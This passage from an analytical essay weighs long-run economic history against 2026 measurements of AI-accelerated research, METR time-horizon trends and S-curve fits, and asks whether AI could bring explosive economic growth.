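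The causes of the steady trend are uncertain too. Roodman argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. The economist Charles Jones suggested population growth as the most plausible source of a constant rate. But American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and growth per head did not fall with it. A rising number of researchers also helped to keep growth steady, but that number will probably grow more slowly too, so Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

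Economists' opinions add less support for slow growth than they seem to. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth per head would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1 per cent. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000, without the longer record or any mention of advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their forecasts probably drew on the same century of data, so the survey adds little evidence for a forecaster who already relies on that data.

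The forecast from long-run history is still weaker than the one from recent growth, because economists measured most of the growth since 1900 and have to guess at most of what came earlier. Davidson would rely more on the recent trend for the near future and increasingly on the long one for later decades. Relying on the recent trend for the near future is sound, but the shift for later decades is harder to defend, because looking further ahead makes the recent trend less reliable without making the ancient figures any better.

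### What researchers measured in 2026

The historical argument depends on machines restoring the loop between output and ideas, and researchers have begun to measure parts of that loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 15 September 2026) collects some of the results. The AI company OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in a comparison of decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 had done so 50 per cent of the time.

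Both results suggest that AI has become more useful in research, but neither shows how much faster research has become. A 100-fold rise can also be small in absolute terms if it starts from almost nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. Their calculation follows a small improvement around the loop:

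1. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, so that training a model of a given ability takes about 1 per cent less computing power.
2. At the same computing power, the next model scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score.
3. The better model raises research effort by some percentage, x, for each point on the index.
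4. An extra 1 per cent of research effort eventually improves efficiency by another 1 per cent.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the second improvement is larger than the first. This requires 0.065 × x to exceed 1 per cent, so x must be above about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers little clear benefit at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, but they expect the figure to be rising.

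The conclusion is sensitive to estimates that researchers dispute. The threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several other estimates. The table changes only that number:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold for x |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would work out at 19 per cent per point, which would also be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own models.

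Faster AI research might still have little effect on the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that raise output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

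Cunningham and colleagues also cite forecasts of AI progress. In August 2025, METR reported forecasts of whether effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are about different events, and none is about how fast the world economy will grow.

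### Short trends have the same problem

Forecasters who use recent AI data still have to choose which curve to fit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by this account progress had already begun to slow. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a proportional error in an early model as much weight as one in a recent model. The S-curve was fitted to the horizons themselves, so recent models had the most influence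 on the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, and claim only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

Their S-curve soon failed. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its steepest point. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of under two hours by METR's estimates at the time, so a curve that was steepest then should level off below four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

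This doesn't establish that the trend is exponential. Ge and colleagues also describe a model in which basic language ability and reasoning follow separate S-curves that are multiplied together. They prove that a series of such curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. We can't tell from the fitted curve whether another S-curve will arrive, and Hanson's growth modes have the same problem.

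### When direct evidence should count for more

Direct evidence should outweigh the long record when it tests a link that is only an assumption in the historical argument. In Christiano's example of what might be a decisive observation, an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. It would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later.

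Suppose the first stage of this would be 20 times as likely if explosive growth were coming as if it were not. Suppose also that the opposite result, in which machines do nearly all research for a decade while growth stays at 3 per cent, would be 10 times as likely if explosive growth were not coming. The table starts from a 10 per cent probability of explosive growth and gives the historical argument a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

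| What people observe | Probability without history | Probability with history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 14% |
| An automated sector adds 5 points to growth | 69% | 77% |
| Machines do nearly all research, but growth stays at 3 per cent | 1.1% | 1.6% |

In the last two rows, the new evidence moves the forecast much further than history does, but neither has happened yet. The measurements from 2026 mostly concern research inside a few AI companies and are most useful for forecasting the next few years. They are poor evidence about the 2080s, for which a forecaster still has to choose a starting probability based on little besides growth theory and history.
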